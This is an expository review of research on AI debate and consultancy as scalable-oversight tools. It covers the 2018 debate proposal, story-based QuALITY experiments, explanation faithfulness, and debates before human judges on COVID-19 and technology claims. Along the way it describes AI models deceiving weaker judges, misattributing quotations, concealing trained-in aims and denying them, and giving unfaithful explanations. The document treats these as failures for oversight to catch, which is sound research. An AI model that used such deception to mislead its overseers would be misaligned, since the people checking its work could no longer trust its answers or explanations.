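# Adversarial exchanges between AI models as a way to expose their reasoning and catch hidden failures

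## What an adversarial exchange is and which failures it is meant to expose

An adversarial exchange uses one AI model to check the output of another. One model gives an answer or an explanation, a second model challenges it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides what to believe. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. In some formats, two models argue for opposite answers. In others, a critic looks for errors in finished work, or a questioner asks a model follow-up questions and compares the replies with its earlier ones, which is called cross-examination. Much of the research belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

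Auditors need adversarial exchanges whenever they have to sign off on a report, a proof or a program from a model that knows more about the subject than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model an unreliable expert, meaning one that has access to the truth but may not report it accurately. The same problem affects training. Developers commonly tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training shifts the model towards whatever earns high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones that look true, this training rewards answers for looking true, whether or not they are.

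### Roles and comparison conditions

In a debate, two models argue against each other before the judge, often with one answer assigned to each. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a version with a proposer, which works out an answer and argues for it, and a critic, which agrees or disagrees and explains why. The judge may not see everything the debaters write. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters wrote out their thinking before each argument, but the judge saw only the arguments, which were written to win the debate.

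To score a judge, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They usually take a non-expert and test whether the exchange raises that person to an expert's level. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the common stand-in for this difference in expertise, an information gap in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not.

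If judges who read debates pick the right answer 80% of the time, that figure means little by itself, because they might have scored the same without reading anything or by trusting one model's answer. So experimenters also have the judges answer the same questions alone. When the debaters can see a text that the judges can't, experimenters can run this test twice, once without the text, which gives a floor, and once with it, which gives something close to a ceiling.

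Michael and colleagues added another condition, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer. They intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model argues as hard for falsehoods as for truths.

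Beating consultancy is limited evidence that debate works. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, and debate can look good just because the judge is gullible. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. They would count it as strong evidence if debate clearly beat the judge alone and matched the judge who has the text. Elasky and colleagues also object to the forced advocacy, since a model that must defend an answer it would reject may be an artificially poor opponent. Open consultancy, which Roger proposed in 2024 in *Open consultancy*, lets the model choose its side. Kenton and colleagues tested this too and found that judges were as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right one. They paired it with open debate, where one debater chooses an answer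 and the other must oppose it.

An adversarial exchange should also help people score higher than they would by copying the model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) picked questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Anyone who copies its answers scores 75%, so a method that brings people to 70% does worse than copying. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people conversing with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right, though harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. A participant who answered the questions she knew and copied the model's answers to the rest could have outscored both the model alone and people alone without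 checking anything.

### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of using debate this way. In its proposed game, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A model would be trained by playing it against itself many times.

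The proposal depends on the assumption that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies gets caught and loses, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never gets a full list of the merits of either place. The debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that line is informative because each side picked its strongest reply.

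Irving and colleagues formalise this for an idealised judge, an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (roughly, fast enough to be practical) and returns true or false. On its own, *H* can solve the problems in the complexity class P. If one advocate may supply evidence *x* for *H* to check, the answer to a question *q* is yes when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This extends the solvable problems to NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that some opening statement survives every possible objection. If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best moves in board games of limited length.

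Counting primes shows how a weak judge can catch an error in work it could not do itself. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500, and the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime but cannot do the full count. The debater must also state a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to 78,500. Since the total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If the debater had given the true total, the opponent would have had no false half to point to.

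Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and people arguing in prose differ from them considerably. The opponent has to be able to say which half is false, and in informal argument this is not always possible. A dishonest debater may build a chain of argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no concise rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises this difficulty, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. The debate must also come down to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

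### The pixel game

Their experiment grounded the debate in pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and the debater whose digit it scored higher won.

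| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The first column of percentages gives the accuracy of the judge alone, and the others give the share of games that the honest debater won. With fixed claims, the test was harsh on the honest debater because Irving and colleagues played each image against all nine possible lies and counted it as a win for the liar if any one of them worked. Fixing the claims still helped the honest debater a great deal, because a liar without that constraint can shift towards whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels favour.

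The lies that still succeeded mostly involved a few digits. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

The result is weak evidence for debate in general. The debaters were a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The judge had no prior opinions and could not be swayed by charm. A dishonest debater could not fake pixels, so it could mislead only through its choice of which ones to reveal. The experiment also compared debate with random pixels, not with consultancy, in which a single advocate would have chosen all six. The game supports only the narrower claim that a weak judge does better with pixels chosen by two opponents than with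 random ones when neither side can fake evidence or change its claim.

Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people debating in ordinary language. The debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. If a debater lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal that pixel and win, so choosing not to reveal it conceded the point. They found lying extremely difficult, but they played only informally.

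### Three kinds of hidden failure

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule, which can be extended to cover everything an exchange might be used to expose. An organiser has a model draw up the programme.

The programme may look clean and yet put one speaker in two rooms at eleven o'clock. That is a wrong answer that looks right.

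Or the schedule has no conflicts, but the model gave the opening slot to a speaker whom the organiser had called a friend in her request, and the note attached to the programme cites the size of that speaker's audience. The schedule may be perfectly good, but the model does not state that the friendship influenced it.

Or somebody may have trained the model to give the best slots to one sponsor's employees and to deny this when asked. The model then conceals an aim that it will also pursue in next year's programme. Concealing knowledge is the same kind of failure, for instance when the model has information that a speaker has cancelled and withholds it.

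### Claims about the world and claims about the model

The organiser can check the claim "This schedule has no conflicts" against the records of speakers and rooms without knowing how the model arrived at it. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency. They require that a check have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and violates at least one, checking one requirement picked at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/*J*. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given such a minimum probability and a limit on how often the reviewer makes a mistake in a check, the reviewer can keep the risk of ever accepting a false claim below a level fixed in advance.

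The formula also shows why an opponent is useful. If a timetable must meet 200 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. A critic that has found the double booking can point it out, and the organiser then only has to check two lines of the timetable.

The explanation "I gave her the opening slot because of her audience" is a claim about how the model made its choice. Attendance records can show that her audience is large, but not whether its size affected the choice. Reading the explanation more closely does not settle this either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation.

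The check needs some access to what the model does. The organiser could delete the word "friend" from her request and run the model again. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a similar protocol by Javadov and colleagues for models that take both images and text. They remove or restore one kind of input and compare the model's behaviour with its account of how much it depends on that input. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states. Either way, the explanation must be able to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) illustrates this condition with 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues. An explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

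An opposing model does not automatically have this access. It can argue that the story about the audience is false, but that leaves the judge with two conflicting stories. Irving and colleagues suggested a variant in which each debater receives the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute, since the judge does not read activations.

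### Faithful, plausible and legible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate. An explanation is legible if a weaker reader can follow and check it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility by scoring how well a person can follow a model's written reasoning, regardless of how good the reasoning is. It separately scores whether all the needed reasoning is there. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test of whether a weaker model can successfully continue a half-finished piece of reasoning.

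Suppose a user writes "Surely 2047 isn't prime?" and a model agrees because of the word "surely", without doing any arithmetic. A complete record of the activations that led from that word to the answer would be a faithful explanation, but no reader could follow it or find it plausible. The explanation "Specialists have long known that this number has factors" is plausible, but it offers no step to check and had nothing to do with the answer. The explanation "It is 3 × 682" is legible, since anyone can do the multiplication, but it is neither faithful nor plausible, because the model did no arithmetic and the product is 2046.

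The explanation "It is 23 × 89" is correct, convincing and easy to check, and it proves that 2047 is not prime. It is still unfaithful, which matters if the same user asks in the same tone about 2053, because the tone could lead the model to say that 2053 is not prime when it is. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can be a valid proof without being the computation the model performed, and can leave out factors that changed the answer. Experimenters have tried to measure how often models leave out such factors.

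Faithfulness and legibility may improve together in practice. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for faithfulness also raised legibility scores, as judged by another language model, by an average of 1.5 points. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful one will ever be found, so they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

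That question is separate from whether the explanation helps anybody, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls utility. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in the input and presents them as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights shows how the model reached its answer. Judges in a debate could likewise become more accurate because the arguments happen to look better when the answer is right.

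## Debates about a story the judge has not read

Four experiments published between 2022 and 2024 tested debate on the same collection of reading-comprehension questions. The collection, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), contains multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Everyone who wrote or checked questions about a text had read all of it. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming and simple searching often fail. Human accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for the models that Pang and colleagues tested.

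Many of the texts are science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. They suit a debate because the judge has probably not read them and cannot work out an invented plot from general knowledge. Each question comes with four answers, but the debate experiments kept only the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### One and two turns of written argument

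Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

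The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question, long enough to scroll through the story but not to read 5,000 words. They rotated through three conditions, and three judges answered each question in each condition. Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by who had found the wrong answer tempting when Pang's group built the collection.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
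|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy for all three groups of questions. Adding the arguments lowered it, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The judges did not state their confidence, so the study has no results on calibration, the match between how sure judges are and how often they are right. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

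The two sides had written independently, so neither had pointed out a flaw in the other's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had new writers reply to the old arguments. Of 32 judges, they kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges could again consult the story, and had up to five minutes per judgment. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the replies. In the comparison condition, they saw snippets without arguments.

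Judges could also abstain. At first the pay made it worthwhile to answer if they were at least 60% sure, and later only if they were at least 75% sure.

| Shown with the story | Sureness needed to answer | Judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 60% | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets | 60% | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets | 75% | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
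| Snippets | 75% | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments nor the replies significantly changed accuracy. Parrish and colleagues give no calibration score, but under the lenient pay scheme, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Poor writing is unlikely to explain these results. Raters who had read four of the stories gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 90% of the replies defending right answers and 85% of those defending wrong ones clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. Some questions, such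 as those about a story's mood, were a matter of interpretation, and both answers could be defensible.

Both experiments were a hard test of debate because the judges in the comparison condition lacked only the argument. They could look things up in the story, and they had the snippets that the writers had picked out.

### Human debaters and judges without the text

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer every round, and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the single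 expert had double the character limits, so a round could contain as much text as a round of debate.

The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately with 50% on each answer scores −1. Ending at 90% on the right answer scores −0.15 before the penalty for extra rounds, and ending at 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.32. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

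| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Calibration error is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and the share of answers they got right, calculated here by grouping judgments into ten-point confidence bands. Judges of human debates also had the lowest calibration error, but they were right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

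The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The conditions also started at different times. Consultancy began in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the GPT-4 sessions followed in July. The pool of participants changed over those months. No condition had judges answer without a transcript, but in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so they started with almost no basis for choosing an answer.

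With GPT-4 as the expert, the advantage of debate disappeared, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer, choosing correctly 74% of the time, because its honest arguments did not fully remove their doubts. As a debater, GPT-4 repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted came from passages it had already used.

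### Model debaters and three baselines

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried to make the models argue better by using best-of-16 sampling. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second copy that had not seen the story picked the one it found most convincing. A debate lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each. Debaters had at most 150 words per turn and consultants 300.

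Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgments. The researchers also used language models as judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of these models.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only ("naive") | 60% | 48% |
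| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | not tested | 92.5% |

A naive judge reads no arguments, so the human judges' 28-point gain over the naive baseline, from 60% to 88%, measures how much two debaters and their quotations help. Their 10-point gain over consultancy, from 78% to 88%, measures what an opponent adds to a single advocate. For the model judge, these gains are 28 and 22 points. Khan and colleagues ran the human naive test separately, on a batch of 24 questions, so the 60% and the 88% come from different tests.

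The study did not test people who had read the whole story, but it cites 89% accuracy from the work on *QuALITY* as a lower bound for such readers. Human judges of debates came close to that figure.

Judges who could question the debaters after each round were only as accurate as those who just read a finished transcript. In both versions, judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

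Human judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and tended to be underconfident. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments with at least 75% confidence from the debates without questioning, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. The model judges were overconfident. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet still had more than 98% confidence in its choice, so Khan and colleagues ran each model judgment in both orders.

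They then tested what happens as debaters get more persuasive. Twenty versions of the models debated in a tournament and received Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ in a share 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)) of debates, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them. The models were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive, because selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants more when they were wrong.

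This agrees with what Michael and colleagues saw when they switched from GPT-4 to skilled people as debaters. The result is encouraging for debate, but training had rewarded these models for honesty, and some conceded when told to defend a falsehood, which reveals the answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues reworded their prompts and chose the most plausible wrong answers to reduce concessions, and they leave open whether debate would work on models that try to deceive.

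### How a quotation becomes evidence

A judge without the story cannot tell an accurate claim about it from an invention. Khan and colleagues expected that without some form of verified evidence, a dishonest debater could simply make up another plot in which its answer was right. Their remedy is a small program:

1. The debater marks some words as a quotation.
2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and from the story, and searches the story for exactly that sequence of words.
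3. If it finds the sequence, it labels the quotation verified, and if not, unverified. Words in ordinary quotation marks get no check and count as unverified.
4. The judge, under instructions to trust only verified quotations, now knows that these words occur in the story.
5. The opponent, who has the story too, can look up where the words come from and quote whatever the first debater left out.

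The fourth step does not establish who is speaking, when, or whether the words support the claim. One of the debates Khan and colleagues reproduce shows why the fifth step matters. The question concerned a girl called Teena and her friend Eddie. The wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike. Its defender quoted Eddie explaining how scientists put pieces of certain elements into holes drilled in a uranium pile. The quotation was verified, and it did show Eddie teaching someone about isotopes.

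The opponent replied that this conversation took place at dinner, long after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother: "if you could explain what a radioisotope is, Eddie." Her presence suggests that the two children were not alone in the hills, though it does not prove that there was a dinner. The first debater complained that the opponent was too focused on timing, but never showed that the lesson happened on the hike. The judge assigned a probability of 85% to the right answer.

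The method failed in another debate, about a story in which two characters in Tangier tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for meat, since his people eat humanoids, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's speech accurately but attributed it to Paul. The opponent correctly objected that the narrator was speaking, but kept repeating Paul's line about meat, which didn't identify its speaker either. The judge saw two verified quotations and contradictory claims about who had said them, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. The line after the tourist speech begins "Paul frowned", and quoting it too would have helped show that Paul was the listener.

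The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong judgments in the human-judged debates. Michael and colleagues had their system certify quotations in much the same way. Their interface also listed the quotations in story order, which makes a false chronology easier to spot.

In these two experiments, the judge could check a debater's claims only against passages quoted from the story. The results do not depend on the arguments faithfully explaining the models' reasoning. The experimenters assigned each model an answer to defend, so its arguments do not necessarily show how it would have answered the question. Each model also planned its arguments in private notes that neither the judge nor its opponent saw.

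### Better checking or just more text?

Debate may help here only because two debaters who have read the story find the few sentences the judge needs to answer the question. If so, the results provide little evidence about whether debate would help a judge who already has all the relevant text but still cannot tell whether an argument is sound.

Some of the evidence supports this. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reports that most questions in *QuALITY* as a whole can be solved by extracting paragraphs. The debates used harder questions, and Michael and colleagues dropped any that careful readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context. But in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges benefited from snippets and not from arguments. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Accuracy was highest when debaters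 could only quote and fell when they could only argue. Adding prose to the quotations made the dishonest side more convincing.

This also suggests how the early null results and the later gains could both be right. In 2022, the judges who saw no arguments still had the snippets and the story, so the experiments isolated the effect of the arguments. The later experiments compared debate with consultancy or with nothing, and an opponent changes which parts of the story the judge sees.

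The gains depend more on who selects the text than on how much of it the judge sees. Michael and colleagues report that human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, yet judges did worse with consultants. One of Khan's consultants had to argue that Haron Gorka was unknown in town because he was using a fake name. In the story, he is a visitor from another star system, and a fellow traveler speaks of their centuries of journeys "from our home near Canopus". The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but the consultant never quoted the line about Canopus, as an opponent would have had good reason to do. The judge chose the fake-name answer with 55% confidence. Judges failed to extract the key evidence in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong.

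The objection is partly right. Debate gives the judge a better selection of the text, because neither side can keep a damaging passage hidden. This helps when an expert might leave things out, but it is different from helping a judge follow difficult reasoning. The benefit also doesn't always require the debaters to reply to each other. Model judges in Khan's experiments did best after only one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an advantage for models trained to debate even when neither side could respond to the other.

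One way to separate the two effects is to remove the information gap, which Khan and colleagues had tried before settling on stories. They had two copies of GPT-4 debate, with a third as judge, on ten sets of questions where none of them had any extra text. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on every set except TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from the arguments of two GPT-4 debaters either. Kenton and colleagues later compared debate with the judge answering alone on tasks without hidden text, and got mixed results.

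These failures fit the view that most of the gain came from the text, but they could have other causes. In mathematics or general knowledge, a model told to defend a wrong answer often could not build a plausible case and conceded. A judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore them and answer from memory. On very hard science questions, Khan and colleagues had the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue well. They also suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments to benefit, and they had not trained any of the models to debate in these tests. The story experiments therefore support using debate when the judge lacks the evidence, but they don't show that it helps a judge who lacks the skill to answer the question.

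## Debates before human judges who start with wrong beliefs

The judges in the story debates had no opinion about the answer because they did not know the stories. People judging a claim about face masks or nuclear fusion usually do have an opinion, and may read a debate looking for support for it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried debate on questions like these, where the main obstacle is what the judge already believes rather than a hidden story.

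### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection whose labels experts had verified against journal articles. A claim might be, for example, that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge marked a claim true or false and stated their confidence, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant before answering again. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The models could cite reference sources, so they had access to some evidence the judge had not read.

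| Judges | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

The last two columns give shares of all sessions, and follow from the published accuracies and the share of answers that changed.

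Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy turned wrong answers into right ones equally often. Debate came out ahead because it talked far fewer judges out of right answers. An opponent makes it harder to persuade a judge of either the truth or a falsehood. In consultancy, which has no opponent, judges who started wrong came round 74.7% of the time when the consultant defended the truth, and judges who started right gave in 50.7% of the time when the consultant defended a falsehood.

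Debate corrected 33.3% of the judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, the hardest case, while consultancy corrected 41.9%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that debate is especially good at correcting firmly held mistaken beliefs.

The sceptics were also almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, judging 62.0% of the claims correctly compared with 64.2%. Rahman and colleagues had selected them for their unusual opinions about the pandemic, but these opinions did not lead to many more errors about the particular claims.

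Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did worse.

### Claims about new technology

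Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, looked for subjects on which about half of their participants would start with a wrong belief. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, controlled fusion and exoplanets. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues call participants who chose the correct statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous".

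Participants then chose between two specific statements. For example, one choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up because they were not viable. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debate on supersonic flights, one copy pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

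The study included 507 people across five experiments, but the main comparison is between 92 who read a debate and 80 who talked to a consultant. Two more groups also read a debate and answered alone before a group discussion, so those individual answers repeat the main experiment.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
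| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028), but the small loss in the last row is not. As with the COVID-19 claims, debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but debate misled far fewer.

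### How much of the gain is luck

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. A group that scores unusually badly by luck will tend to score better on a second try, even if nothing changes in between. Some bad luck seems likely here. At the start, erroneous judges in the debate group picked the right specific statement only 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 37.5% in the other four experiments. If the debate had only made all 92 people guess again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise is more than half of the reported gain.

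The switches show that this can't be the full explanation. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answer. Since 54 of the 92 had started wrong, random changes would have produced 13 or 14 switches from wrong to right and 9 or 10 from right to wrong. Instead, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong.

The two groups that went on to a discussion are a better check, because they started near 50% and had no low score to recover from. They gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Neither gain is significant by itself after adjustment, but across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate probably helped, by closer to 10 points than 16.

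An accuracy of 58.6% is still low for a choice between two statements, where guessing would average 50%. In the main debate group alone, final accuracy was 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, which is compatible with guessing. The erroneous judges in that group improved greatly, from 20% to 44.4%, but most of them were still wrong after the debate.

The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Debate judges ended up 8.9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, but with groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in four. The groups differ more clearly in how much their accuracy changed, but their unequal starting points distort that measure. Debate judges also read a finished debate, whereas consultancy judges had to question the consultant themselves, and average pay was £16.93 an hour for the debate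 and £11.48 for the consultancy.

Carro and colleagues further suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, with an adjusted *p* of 1.0 for the comparison with chance. This result doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero either, since adjusting for many tests can raise an unimpressive *p* to its maximum.

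They argue that this group finished about as accurate as the group that answered the debated question. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have disappeared entirely on related questions without the experiment detecting it. The questions asked before and after the debate also differed, and may not have been equally hard.

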